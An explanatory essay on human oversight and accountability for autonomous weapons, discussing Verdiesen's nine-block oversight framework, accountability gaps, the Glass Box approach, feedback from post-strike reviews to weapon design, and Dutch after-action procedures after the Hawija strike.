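# Human oversight of autonomous weapons through political, legal, professional and administrative accountability

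## Accountability, oversight and autonomous weapons: the basic concepts

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Human oversight of such weapons is their supervision and review by institutions such as military inspectorates, audit offices, parliaments and courts. Much of this oversight happens after an attack, when somebody has to explain what the weapon did and why people used it that way. The explanation can help establish who is accountable for the attack. It can also give engineers, lawyers and commanders a reason to change the weapon, or the rules for its use, before the next attack.

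States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology supported by the Royal Netherlands Army, compares many competing definitions and adopts the wording of two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV. Under their definition, which is narrower than the one above, a person decides to deploy the weapon, the weapon then finds and attacks targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself while an operator watches and can abort the attack is an autonomous weapon under the wider definition but not under the Dutch one. This difference matters because some of Verdiesen's conclusions hold only for weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

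Systems of this kind were reportedly in use in Ukraine well before 2026. Verdiesen gives the example of the Fortem DroneHunter F700, a radar-controlled drone with artificial intelligence that was protecting Ukrainian energy facilities from Russian attacks in 2023. A drone may be called "autonomous" whether or not a person approves each interception, so the example is weak evidence that a weapon fully meeting either definition was in use.

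### What accountability requires

In political speech, "accountable" is mostly a term of praise for governments that are open, fair and responsive. That sense is too broad to test whether a particular official or military unit answers to anybody. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, Bovens narrowed the word to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, a body that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

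Much of what is called accountability fails this test. A defence ministry that publishes the number of its air strikes is transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability, because published information is not necessarily scrutinised by any particular forum. Consultation also fails, because it gathers opinions before a decision and does not require anyone to justify anything.

Scholars have argued most about the consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", however, so that ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, still count as forums. Consequences may also be indirect. For example, an audit office exposes mismanagement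 and suggests improvements, parliament puts pressure on the minister, and the minister puts pressure on the agency. Such indirect routes matter for weapons because the body that discovers a fault will often have no power to order a change in the software.

Verdiesen takes over from the same article a list of five types of accountability, which differ mainly in the forum:

- Political accountability follows the chain of delegation in a democracy. Public servants answer to ministers, and ministers to the representatives whom voters elect.
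- Legal accountability brings the actor before a court, which applies specific laws and responsibilities. It is the least ambiguous type.
- Administrative accountability is the work of independent supervisors outside the courts, such as audit offices and ombudsmen.
- Professional accountability rests on codes of conduct and practices that a profession draws up for itself and that its own supervisory bodies enforce. Hospitals and schools are the usual examples.
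- Social accountability is what public organisations feel they owe to interest groups, non-governmental organisations and the public, through public reporting or citizens' panels. It may not be full accountability at all, because these audiences lack the means to judge and sanction and their relationship to the actor is unclear.

A single air strike on the wrong building can lead to several kinds of accountability. The unit may have to answer to its superiors, the minister to parliament and the state to a civil court.

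A commander can control a crew without holding it accountable. Suppose a commander radios a drone crew to stay out of a valley where refugees are camping, and the crew turns away. The commander has exercised complete control, but nobody has had to explain or justify anything. Now suppose the crew flies into the valley anyway. The next day, the same commander holds the crew accountable by demanding an explanation and questioning them about it, with the power to take them off duty. Orders, laws and regulations direct conduct in advance, whereas accountability requires people to explain and justify what they have already done. Bovens therefore treats accountability as one form of control among several.

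Some scholars do not separate accountability from control. The public administration scholar Jonathan Koppell writes that if X can induce the behaviour of Y, then Y is accountable to X. By this definition, a missile that follows its program would be accountable to its programmer, even though it cannot justify its actions or be deterred by consequences. The narrower definition avoids this odd result and keeps the obligation to explain with people and organisations.

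### Oversight and control

Laws and policy documents often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how the management and artificial intelligence literature uses the two words and proposes a distinction. Control is operational, takes place before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the event or is part of policy and governance. It detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to prevent future ones.

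Under this division, a boundary that engineers program into a drone before take-off is control, and so is an operator's command to abort. A review of the flight log a week later is oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before anyone deploys it, is also oversight, because finding a weakness does not remove it and somebody must still apply a control.

The distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood illustrate this with a factory line and a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but if they are treated as one system, the inspection is part of how that system controls itself. A military lawyer who watches a video feed and can have an attack called off could likewise be described either way. The distinction is still useful for weapons because it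 separates the people who direct an attack from the institutions that supervise and review it, which usually become involved later and have less information.

Oversight does not guarantee accountability either. An inspector may observe a unit for a year and learn a great deal without anyone in the unit having to explain their actions. Manheim and Homewood stress that every kind of oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. Auditing a log, for example, helps only if the auditors can work out from it what happened.

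Verdiesen also classifies control by when it occurs, using a scheme from Madalina Busuioc's research on the European Union's agencies. Before the event, the party that delegates a task sets limits on what the agent may do. During the event, it keeps informal control over the agent, specifying goals but leaving the actions open. Afterwards, it has given up direct control and can only gather information, discuss it and judge whether the agent stayed within the mandate. This control after the event is accountability, though Manheim and Homewood would classify the same activity as oversight.

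Control in the middle phase, while work is under way, can be strong when people oversee other people. Drawing on interviews with senior practitioners, Busuioc (2009), in *Accountability, Control and Independence*, reported that some agencies had less freedom in practice than their legal rules gave them, because the bodies above them kept controlling them as they worked. No one can exercise this kind of control over a weapon that is out of contact after launch.

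Diplomats have mostly argued over a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 made central to the debate from 2013. It requires, roughly, that people keep informed and effective control over a weapon's use of force. Verdiesen finds the concept insufficient because its meaning varies between fields, and because engineers and soldiers understand control as the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has once a weapon can no longer be recalled.

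### The nine blocks of the oversight framework

Verdiesen's alternative is the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid of three layers and three phases. The technical layer is the weapon, the socio-technical layer contains the people who work with it, and the governance layer contains the institutions that supervise those people. The phases are before, during and after deployment. The table gives the function of each block in the grid and the instrument the Dutch military uses for it with conventional weapons.

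| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Supervision in advance: mission mandate | 2. Oversight during use: targeting process | 3. Review: post-mission evaluation |
| Socio-technical | 4. Control in advance: rules of engagement | 5. Ongoing control: forward air controller | 6. Accountability: after-action report |
| Technical | 7. Input: weapon control status | 8. Feedback: guidance, in some weapons | 9. Output: battle damage assessment |

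For an ordinary air strike, the United Nations or NATO first issues a mandate (block 1 of the grid), which sets the tasks of the mission but contains nothing specific about weapons. The rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, follow from the mandate, along with the chain of command and the area of responsibility (block 4). The rules of engagement limit the choice of weapon control status, which sets how much control people keep over a weapon's fire (block 7).

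During the mission, officers work through the targeting process (block 2), a planning cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which capabilities suit the targets, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. A forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets, can apply different levels of control over weapon release (block 5). A guided missile may still correct its course after release, but most weapons are "fire and forget" and have no feedback loop after launch (block 8).

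After a strike, a battle damage assessment establishes whether it achieved its effect and what collateral damage it caused (block 9). The assessment goes into the after-action report, which a Dutch unit files after each use of a weapon and sends through the military police to the public prosecutor (block 6). Those reports should then inform the public evaluation that the government gives parliament after the mission, which mentions the rules of engagement and the number of times troops used weapons (block 3). The government sometimes commissions another review five years later, at its own discretion.

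Accountability in Bovens's sense involves all three layers. *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022) describes the review after deployment as a process in which a forum in the governance layer holds an actor in the socio-technical layer accountable for conduct in the technical layer. It leaves the link from that review to preparation for the next deployment as future work. By Manheim and Homewood's criteria, only the four blocks of the grid in the two lower layers before and during deployment (blocks 4, 5, 7 and 8) are control, and the other five are oversight.

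Verdiesen improved the grid with comments from academic, military and industry experts, but had not validated it in a structured study and lists this as future work. The instruments in the table come from one country with a functioning parliament and an independent prosecutor. The grid is best used as a checklist for spotting missing institutions, because a filled block shows that an instrument exists but gives little indication of how well it works.

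### Three accountability gaps

Many writers warn that autonomous weapons will open an "accountability gap". As Verdiesen points out, most of them mean a gap in blame, in which the machine kills unlawfully and no human is culpable. A person can be blamed only if they were able to act responsibly, were causally connected to the outcome, and are reasonably suspected of having done something wrong or failed to prevent it. Accountability in the narrow sense requires only that somebody explain what happened, and the explanation may well show that nobody did wrong. A commander can therefore be accountable for an accident even if no one is to blame for it.

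Verdiesen looks for accountability gaps and finds one for each layer of the grid. A scenario from the thesis helps distinguish them. An armed drone protects soldiers clearing a road of improvised bombs. It flies by itself, recognises people, weapons and explosives in images, and has several programmed options for engaging a threat. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Suppose the drone fires, and the movement came from a goatherd.

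A technical accountability gap exists if nobody can retrieve the information on which the drone acted. The operators can report that it fired and what happened as a result, but they cannot give a meaningful account of why it identified a goatherd as a threat, because the designers left no way to find out.

In a socio-technical accountability gap, the information is available and an expert could interpret it, but the operators lack the knowledge or skill to do so. They may also lack the motivation if no one ever asks them. Mary Cummings, an engineer whose work Verdiesen cites, described a related effect in which users of computer decision-support systems come to feel that the machine is in charge, hand their responsibility over to it, and distance themselves morally from the result.

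A governance accountability gap is a lack of institutions for holding people to account. The drone's operators may be able to explain the shot, but no institution exists that can press them, their commander or the engineers to do so. Verdiesen adds that without a proper forum, people at the lower levels are also less protected from the decisions and omissions of the institution above them.

The three gaps need different solutions. For the technical gap, Verdiesen sketches design requirements derived from the value of accountability. The weapon should present the sensor images it used and the variables it weighed, such as the expected collateral damage of alternative attacks. Its software should also let an independent party, for instance a war crimes tribunal, download the changes that machine learning has made to the algorithm. The thesis offers these requirements as orientation and does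 not test them. A weapon that met all of them would still leave the other two gaps open, because the crew might be unable to read even a complete record, and the record would not give anyone the power to summon witnesses.

### Why two blocks are empty during deployment

Verdiesen uses a definition by the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone to locate the effect of autonomy on the grid. They write autonomy as "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the agent, μ is the matter it decides, and y is the party it does not depend on for that decision. For example, a drone (x) can be autonomous about its route (μ) with respect to an operator (y) who has given it only the coordinates of its destination.

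An agent with executive autonomy chooses its means but not its goals. An agent with goal autonomy sets its own goals, and one with social autonomy can carry them out without other agents. According to Verdiesen, even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, because people set the target criteria and decide to deploy it.

Most blocks in the grid are therefore still filled. Before deployment, there are still a mandate, rules of engagement and human input. Afterwards, a unit can still assess the damage and file a report. The two empty blocks are in the middle column. In the socio-technical layer, no forward air controller or other person directs the specific actions by which the weapon reaches its goal (block 5). In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors those actions (block 2).

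The socio-technical block is empty because nobody can intervene, which follows from the Dutch definition's condition that nobody can stop the attack. Executive autonomy alone would not empty it. In Busuioc's scheme, ongoing control already leaves the particular actions to the agent, and a forward air controller does not fly the aircraft either. A drone with a working radio link and an abort command leaves the block occupied, at least on paper, though the operator may not be able to use the command in time. Manheim and Homewood require a real-time human supervisor to understand the system and its outputs, and to be able to intervene before the harm occurs. Some systems act too fast for a supervisor to do so.

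An artillery shell cannot be recalled after firing, but nobody speaks of an accountability gap for shells, because a person chose the target beforehand and a forum can demand reasons for that decision. An autonomous weapon selects its particular target after launch, when nobody controls it. The people involved can explain why they chose the criteria and why they sent the weapon to that place, but they cannot explain why it attacked one vehicle and spared the next unless the machine's records show the reason.

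The governance block was empty before weapons became autonomous. Verdiesen found no process in the academic literature by which an institution oversees a weapon during its use. In military practice the targeting process serves this purpose, but the armed forces run it themselves and no independent institution monitors it, whatever the weapon. Autonomy makes this gap more serious. A forum can at least question the people who chose the target and released the weapon in a conventional strike, but it has no such witnesses if nobody followed an autonomous weapon's attack as it unfolded.

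Verdiesen argues that without independent monitoring during deployment, no institution can confirm that an after-action report describes what happened, which also weakens the later review in the right-hand column. The remedy in Verdiesen's 2022 abstract leaves the socio-technical block unchanged and treats it as a black box. People would monitor the weapon's observable behaviour from the governance layer and verify it in the technical layer, checking it against norms they had set beforehand. A reviewer could then compare the monitoring record with the unit's own account, although monitoring alone would not let anyone stop the attack.

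## The missing link from review back to design

When an inquiry establishes that an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong people, and why, its findings will help prevent another such attack only if somebody uses them to change the weapon or the rules for its use. Verdiesen drew arrows between the blocks of the oversight grid to show how information should travel, and found research behind most of them. Verdiesen's thesis covers the route from values to requirements and monitoring. Research on explainable artificial intelligence covers the step from checking a machine's behaviour to understanding its conduct, and Bovens covers the step from an actor's conduct to the forum. But the arrow from the forum back to the people who prepare the next deployment was still a gap in the research.

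### How findings travel between the Dutch instruments

To learn from a mission, somebody must apply the findings of the after-action reports and post-mission review (the right-hand column of the grid) to the rules of engagement and mission mandate (the left-hand column).

According to Verdiesen, reviews lead to changes more often in the two lower layers than in the governance layer. The armed forces can adjust the rules of engagement after reading after-action reports, then adapt forward air controllers' procedures to match. Both the rules and the procedures are within the military's influence. For example, if reports show that crews keep firing close to a market, their readers can press for a tighter rule without renegotiating the mission.

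The mandate is harder to change because the United Nations or NATO drafts it, whereas each country conducts its own post-mission review. If a Dutch review concluded that the next mandate needed different wording, the Netherlands would have to persuade the other member states. This explanation is plausible but untested. Verdiesen offers it only as a possible reason, and gives no count of reviews and no example of a finding that failed to reach a later mandate.

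The military may also have less freedom to change the rules of engagement than this account suggests. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the legislator as setting those rules. If that is right, part of the lower loop also runs through an institution outside the armed forces.

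Verdiesen recommends feeding the findings of post-mission reviews into the mandate. This would probably do little about a fault in an autonomous weapon, because the mandate contains nothing specific about weapons. Changing the rules of engagement would help more but would leave the weapon unchanged. If a drone's software mistakes shepherds' staffs for rifles, for example, the command can forbid its use over grazing land after the first incident. But the software will still make the same mistake, and a unit in another country, operating under different rules, may discover it again.

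None of the nine Dutch instruments in the grid is a procedure for changing a weapon's design. Pesch, cited by Verdiesen, argues that engineers also lack an institution that would regularly make them reflect on the values in their designs. As a result, people can evaluate and adjust a design's moral effects only after it enters society. For weapons, that means after use, which makes it all the more important to have a way to get findings from the battlefield back to designers.

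### The Glass Box approach

A reviewer can tell an engineer what to change only if both know what the weapon was supposed to do. The Glass Box approach, which Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues published in 2019 for intelligent systems in general, is a method for writing this down in a form that people can check. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) adapted it to drones in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*. The glass box is the set of transparent checks around the drone's software, which itself remains a black box.

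The work begins before deployment, with the "interpretation" stage. Stakeholders, ideally including the operators and legal advisers, choose the relevant values, such as lawfulness. Nobody can test a drone for lawfulness directly, so the stakeholders derive norms that prescribe or forbid particular actions, such as a norm that the drone must obey the flight rules. They then break each norm down into more concrete ones until they reach requirements that somebody can check from outside, such as staying below a maximum height and away from airports.

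The result is a hierarchy with values at the top and requirements at the bottom. Meeting a concrete norm "counts as" meeting the more abstract norm above it, but only in a given context. A height limit that satisfies the flight rules over open country may not do so near a city. The stakeholders therefore have to revise the norms whenever the context changes. This takes work, but Verdiesen and colleagues see it as an advantage because it forces the organisation to think about the particular risks of each situation.

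In the "observation" stage, observers assign one or more tests to each requirement. A test may be a simple yes-or-no check or an elaborate statistical analysis. Software can flag a drone that leaves its planned path, or a person can compare the routes by hand. Observers then use the results to assess the higher levels of the hierarchy. If the log shows that the drone flew too high, the drone broke the flight rules, and the observers can report that the flight did not respect the value of lawfulness.

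Thorough tests can delay operations. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that an organisation might run the less crucial ones at random intervals, or modify a requirement to make it easier to check. But the easier version may no longer express the value it came from.

When a test reveals a violation, the matter goes to review, where a forum can demand an explanation from the people involved. The norms cover these people as well as the drone, and can require an operator to get authorisation, carry out a safety check before take-off and look through the collected data afterwards. The review may therefore find that the drone worked properly but a person skipped a step. The outcome should then go back to the interpretation stage. If drones keep breaking the same requirement, the engineers may change the drone, or the stakeholders may decide that the requirement was wrong.

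Verdiesen and colleagues monitor only the software's inputs and outputs because manufacturers often treat the software as proprietary, and the people who respond to the monitoring may lack the training to understand it. The method also works with any kind of algorithm. But a reviewer using it can establish that a drone entered a forbidden zone, but not why. That may be enough to start an inquiry, though an engineer who has to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause.

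### The surveillance-drone model

To try out the approach, Verdiesen and colleagues simulated the procedures around the flight of an unarmed military surveillance drone. They used Coloured Petri Nets, a modelling language that represents a process as a network of states and events, with tokens marking the current state. Roughly, a successful check adds a token and lets the process continue, while a failed check sends the process down another branch. They based the steps on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on an American military manual for unmanned aircraft.

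The drone must stay within its area of operation, not cross a restricted operating zone, and avoid an electronic warfare threat. These three norms come from the ministry's existing operational rules, so the model starts partway down the hierarchy and omits the choice of values.

Before the flight, the planners check that they have a map and that the weather is good enough for the camera. They then check the three norms. If they do not know the boundaries of the area of operation, for example, they request them and repeat the check. Once they have everything, they calculate the flight path and seek approval. If they are refused, they go back and resolve the reason. After approval, they request a drone and fly the mission, and the drone then returns to the pool.

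After the flight, the evaluators carry out two parallel checks by hand, comparing the flight with the three norms and the actual path with the planned one. If the drone crossed the restricted zone, they note the violation in a debrief report, which also records what went according to plan. Drafting this report is the last step of the model.

The simulation shows that people can set criteria before a flight and evaluate them afterwards without looking inside the software. This is a modest result, and the authors call the model a toy example. It leaves out some steps of real mission planning, covers only one kind of drone, and assumes that nobody has contact with the drone in the air. The Glass Box approach was meant to supply the monitoring that the grid lacks during deployment, but in the simulation all the checking happens before take-off or after landing.

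The three norms are also unusually easy to test, because each corresponds to an area on a map and reviewers can check compliance against a record of the drone's positions. Reviewers of an armed drone would have to assess norms such as proportionality, which can't be checked on a map. Elsewhere in the thesis, Verdiesen asked experts about the values at stake in using an autonomous weapon and received twelve usable sets of answers. The experts considered proportionality relevant, along with safety, predictability, explainability and several other values. Verdiesen did not translate these values into observable norms for the model. She expresses confidence that somebody could, but leaves open how far the translation could go. The hardest part of the approach, turning a disputed value into a testable requirement, therefore remains untried for weapons.

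The model also fits awkwardly with the definition of accountability. On the grid, Verdiesen lists the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. A drone cannot explain or justify anything, so the actor would have to be someone like the planner who approved the route. A debrief run by the same organisation is also a weak substitute for an independent forum in the governance layer.

According to Verdiesen and colleagues, planners can use the comments in the debrief report as lessons for the next mission. However, their model has no step that requires anyone to read the comments, and it doesn't link review back to design.

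### The Five-Point feedback system

Verdiesen covers the step from the forum back to the next deployment with a checklist from *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Gigler and Bailur, 2014), a World Bank book about citizens' feedback on public services and development projects. This kind of feedback loop has three steps: people share information, they give feedback on it, and the organisation acts and tells them what it did. Anyone building such a loop has to settle its purpose, the people in it, the process, the tools and the environment.

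For weapons, the link from review back to design is meant to ensure that lessons from a review reach the interpretation stage before the next deployment. These lessons can lead to changes at any level of the hierarchy. Stakeholders might reconsider which values matter, derive different norms from the same values, or keep the norms and correct a technical requirement.

The members of the forum give the feedback, and the forum depends on the type of accountability. Verdiesen assigns a forum and an output to four of Bovens's five types.

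| Type of accountability | Forum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Politicians, in a formal investigation of a minister's conduct | Report with directions, based on a hearing, inquiry or proceedings |
| Legal | Criminal court or war crimes trial | Decision or court order |
| Administrative | Third-party auditing committee | Investigation report with recommendations |
| Professional | Supervisory body within the defence ministry | Recommendations, advice or lessons learned |

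Verdiesen excludes social accountability because it is informal and cannot lead to judgement and sanctions. This follows from the narrow definition of accountability, but it means that villagers who saw an attack, or an organisation that interviewed them, would have no direct way to present their findings to the people who prepare the weapon for its next use. They would first have to persuade a politician, prosecutor or auditor to take up the case.

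Verdiesen recommends, under the heading of environment, that the committees include non-governmental organisations, industry and citizens' groups, and vulnerable stakeholders in particular. An organisation could then contribute as a member of a formal body, but not as a forum in its own right. The proposal does not specify how much classified material these members could see, which would determine how useful their membership was.

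Somebody also has to receive the feedback and act on it. Verdiesen proposes giving this task to the committee that carries out a state's weapons review, the legal examination of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. National procedures differ, so Verdiesen suggests an international standard that would require the committee to incorporate the findings. The choice is sensible, since the committee already examines weapons before use. But three of the four outputs in the table consist of directions or advice, and a criminal court may convict a commander without ruling on the software, so the committee would often have to translate findings about people into technical requirements for a weapon.

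The process determines what information counts as feedback. The World Bank framework distinguishes complaints, suggestions, monitoring and satisfaction, which suit the users of a service. Verdiesen replaces these with one type, information about whether the weapon complied with the criteria that people set before deployment, partly because each additional type requires more staff to respond to it. The timing varies with the type of accountability.

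This restriction makes the system manageable, but it hides an important kind of failure. Suppose the criterion for firing is a recognition score of 99%, and overconfident software identifies a goatherd as an enemy fighter with a score of 99.5%. The drone kills the goatherd while complying with every criterion, so a feedback system that collects only compliance information would record no failure. A reviewer would have to ask whether the criterion itself was adequate.

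The remaining two points add little that is specific to weapons. The members of the forums and committees already have advanced information technology, so Verdiesen recommends using it for the feedback process, provided that the designers of the process use it to include people. As for the environment, the organisers should keep track of whom the participants represent and ensure that the benefits of taking part justify the effort.

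The World Bank framework has its own research basis, but that research concerned a very different activity. The cases in Gigler and Bailur include primary health services for pregnant women in the Indian state of Karnataka and community mapping in places such as Haiti and Kenya. A patient who reports that a clinic was closed knows what went wrong and has an interest in getting it fixed. After a drone strike, the people who know most about the mistake may be dead or afraid of the army that made it. The forum will often depend on information from the armed forces it is judging.

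The incentives that shape how managers and organisations behave are a further difficulty. They appear to be the greatest barrier, according to work by Jacobs on feedback systems that Verdiesen cites. A defence ministry that confirms a fault in its drones may have to ground them, and the manufacturer may have to pay for the repair. The five points, as applied to weapons, give neither of them a reason to want the fault confirmed.

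### A worked example: the 99% criterion

Verdiesen tests the Five-Point system on the scenario of the drone that protects soldiers clearing a road. In this version, three people sit behind the rock and aim weapons at the soldiers. The drone's facial recognition software identifies all three as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence, which meets the criterion. The drone fires without requesting human approval.

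During the after-action review, the Ministry of Defence discovers that the software had scored the three people separately, at 97%, 100% and 100%. The group's average of 99% met the threshold, but the 97% score did not. A third-party auditing committee investigates and finds the cause in the technical requirements, which applied the threshold to the group's average instead of to each person.

The auditing committee and the professional supervisors who conducted the after-action review provide the feedback for the correction. The technical requirement then changes, and the weapon is modified. The weapons review committee assesses the modified drone before anyone deploys it again. The stakeholders are the ministry, the auditing committee and the companies that supply the drone and its software.

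The shortfall of two percentage points looks minor, but a little arithmetic beyond the thesis shows how much worse it can get. For *n* people, a mean of 99% requires the scores to add up to 99*n*. If everyone except one person scores 100%, the others contribute 100(*n* − 1), and the last person needs only

99*n* − 100(*n* − 1) = 100 − *n* per cent.

For a group of three, this gives a lowest possible score of 97%, as in the example. In a group of ten, one person could score as low as 90%, and in a group of fifty, 50%. A drone that requires near-certainty to attack a person alone could therefore attack someone it had barely identified if that person were in a crowd of known fighters. Testers who tried the drone only on small groups would see only small shortfalls.

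Applying the threshold to the average score is more than a programming error, because it affects how risk is divided among people. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that identifications with a score of 97% are correct 97 times out of 100. The expected number of wrongly identified people is then 0.03 in a group with scores of 97%, 100% and 100%, the same as in a group with three scores of 99%. The total risk is equal, but under the average one person may carry all of it. Whether that is acceptable is a question for lawyers and commanders. Verdiesen places the finding at the level of technical requirements, where engineers could correct it without anyone settling that question. It would be better to move the finding up to the level of norms and have somebody decide explicitly that the threshold applies to each person.

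The example also depends on the ministry having the individual scores. A battle damage assessment would not normally show how confident the software was about a particular face. Someone must have designed the drone to record the scores and release them after the mission. The Glass Box approach treats the software as closed, so reviewers would see the scores only if the designers had made them an output.

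Even with the scores, an automatic compliance check might miss the fault. If the engineers derived the check from the same requirement as the weapon's software, it would calculate the same average and report that the drone had complied. The fault arose when somebody translated "99% confidence" into a formula. A reviewer can find it only by comparing the formula with what the people who set the criterion intended.

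The most serious omission is that Verdiesen lists a "change process" for the weapon between the audit and the weapons review but does not say who has the duty to start it. In the general description, the weapons review committee monitors the feedback, responds to it and acts on it, but in the example it comes in only after the modification is finished. The example also does not identify who could overrule the ministry if it read the audit and decided that the repair was too expensive. To close the gap between the forum and the next design, some person or body would need the authority to order the change.

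Verdiesen concludes only that the system can apparently be applied to an autonomous weapon, calls the case a toy example, and states that the system still needs validation. That caution is right, because the example shows only that the steps can be arranged in a coherent order. It involves a fault with a single cause, a complete record and a simple repair, in a ministry that looks for its own mistakes. A harder test would be to trace how far the findings got after a real incident in which several of these conditions were absent.

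### Nested loops with a periodic check

Elands and colleagues propose a different arrangement, the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, in which a group of people keeps responsibility for a system throughout its life. It has four nested loops that run at different speeds. The outermost, governance, produces laws and principles that guide the design loop, where developers decide what users will be able to configure. The configuration loop implements the design and sets limits on the system, and the innermost loop is the system's operation. Experience from operations can start a new round in any of the outer loops.

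A team of stakeholders steers the process. It includes legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers, developers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to make decisions. For a specific system in a specific context, the team assesses the risks of unintentional harm and defines the goals and values. It may then choose a "harm model", an approximate representation of those goals and values that can serve as an instruction to the system. After verification and validation, which may include simulation, the team decides whether the system is under meaningful human control and fit for initial deployment. From then on, a periodic check sends the system back through the process.

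Elands and colleagues illustrate the need for such revisions with a military compound under attack by small armed drones while refugees are approaching. The commander loses the video feed and switches the counter-drone system to fully automatic. Its designers built the system not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. Refugees then report that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, which is a new kind of danger. When new risks arise, they write, the system's objectives and its model of the world must be extended if necessary and possible. If the objectives and model do not cover the situation, a human operator must take over. The commander cannot wait for a redesign during the attack, so the extension would have to come in a later round of design.

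Under this arrangement, the team could find the faulty average in the 99% example during a periodic check, even if nobody had noticed it in an after-action review. The team would also have the mandate to order a correction, which nobody clearly has in Verdiesen's example. However, it would be examining a weapon that it had approved itself, and its members would include the developers and military users. The forums in Verdiesen's system are better placed to ask why the team approved the weapon. A state could combine the two by giving the team the power to change the weapon and requiring it to answer to an outside forum when it declined to do so.

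The TNO proposal is no closer to proven practice. Elands and colleagues describe it as still heavily under research and do not say how often the periodic check should take place. No institution yet exists to judge whether a team adequately represents the stakeholders. The proposal's examples focus on the system's operation, and Elands and colleagues acknowledge that they have worked out the feedback and adjustment processes for governance, design and configuration in less detail.

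## Professional accountability: after-action reviews, codes and supervisors

People who use a weapon usually have to explain its use first to their own organisation. Pilots and drone operators report to a commander, who reports to the ministry, where supervisors can ask questions and start disciplinary proceedings. Verdiesen classifies this as professional accountability, although the supervisors work for the same ministry as the people they judge. Later investigators depend heavily on the records from this internal process.

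### From the strike to the after-action report

Dutch inquiries have documented the process in unusual detail for one conventional air strike. On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s attacked an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The attack caused at least 70 civilian casualties, according to a February 2026 letter to parliament from the Dutch defence ministry (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). The case shows what information a unit collects and who receives it, but not how a unit would explain a machine's choice, because human pilots aimed the weapons.

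Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), which investigated what had happened to video of the Hawija strike's aftermath, describes the first steps in reviewing a strike. An F-16 records its three cockpit displays on a removable disk. After landing, the pilots take their disks to the debriefing room and watch the recordings. They use all available images for a bomb hit assessment, which establishes whether they hit the right target, and put the result in a mission report. They must send this report to the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar within an hour of shutting down the engines.

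The morning after the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment asked for another F-16 to fly over the city and film the damage. It used this footage and another set of images for a first estimate of the effects. A few days later it also had sharper images from an American drone, taken for the Americans' own battle damage assessment.

The commander adds an appraisal to the after-action report before sending it to the military police. The Ministerie van Defensie (2020) told parliament that the military police forward the report to the public prosecutor with a preliminary assessment, and that the prosecutor decides whether to open a fact-finding or criminal investigation.

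The ministry reviews the same report separately. The operations directorate of the Defence Staff, supported by lawyers, examines every after-action report and informs the minister, the commander of the armed forces and the director-general for policy. It investigates further if a report gives it reason to, and always if it suspects civilian casualties. If somebody broke the rules on the use of force, the ministry can open a personnel case alongside the criminal assessment. Dutch defence personnel must cooperate with internal inquiries and answer truthfully, and refusing can count as serious dereliction of duty. The ministry's review therefore meets Bovens's definition of accountability.

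Such inquiries can be slow. In March 2026 the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) told parliament the outcome of an internal inquiry into a Dutch strike in the Iraqi city of Mosul, three years after announcing the inquiry.

In 2008 the law professor Knoops proposed a panel of experts to examine a soldier's use of force before the prosecutor opened an investigation. The minister rejected the idea again in 2020, arguing that the prosecutor had enough military expertise and that the ministry already supervised the use of force. Prosecutors may have enough expertise to assess air strikes and firefights, since they have seen many. It's less certain that they have enough to assess the use of a weapon that chooses its own targets, which may require understanding how a classifier works.

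The 2020 letter specifies who assesses a report, but not who must change procedures in response to a finding. Changes did follow Hawija, but they concern what happens after an attack. The ministry agreed in 2020 to tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal inquiry into suspected civilian casualties. It later tightened its procedure for handling reports of such casualties and set up a contact point for them.

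### What an operator can explain

A supervisor can learn most from an after-action report if its author knows why the weapon hit what it hit. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes such a case from 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

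His commander could have examined each part of this explanation, asking how old the intercepts were and whether the machine-gunners saw the movement themselves or repeated what the snipers had told them. The answers might have led to a new rule, such as requiring a platoon to check the position of its own patrols before firing.

If a drone had selected the location by itself, its operator could have answered for launching it, for the target criteria and for any failure to abort, but only the drone's records could have shown why it mistook Rangers for enemy fighters.

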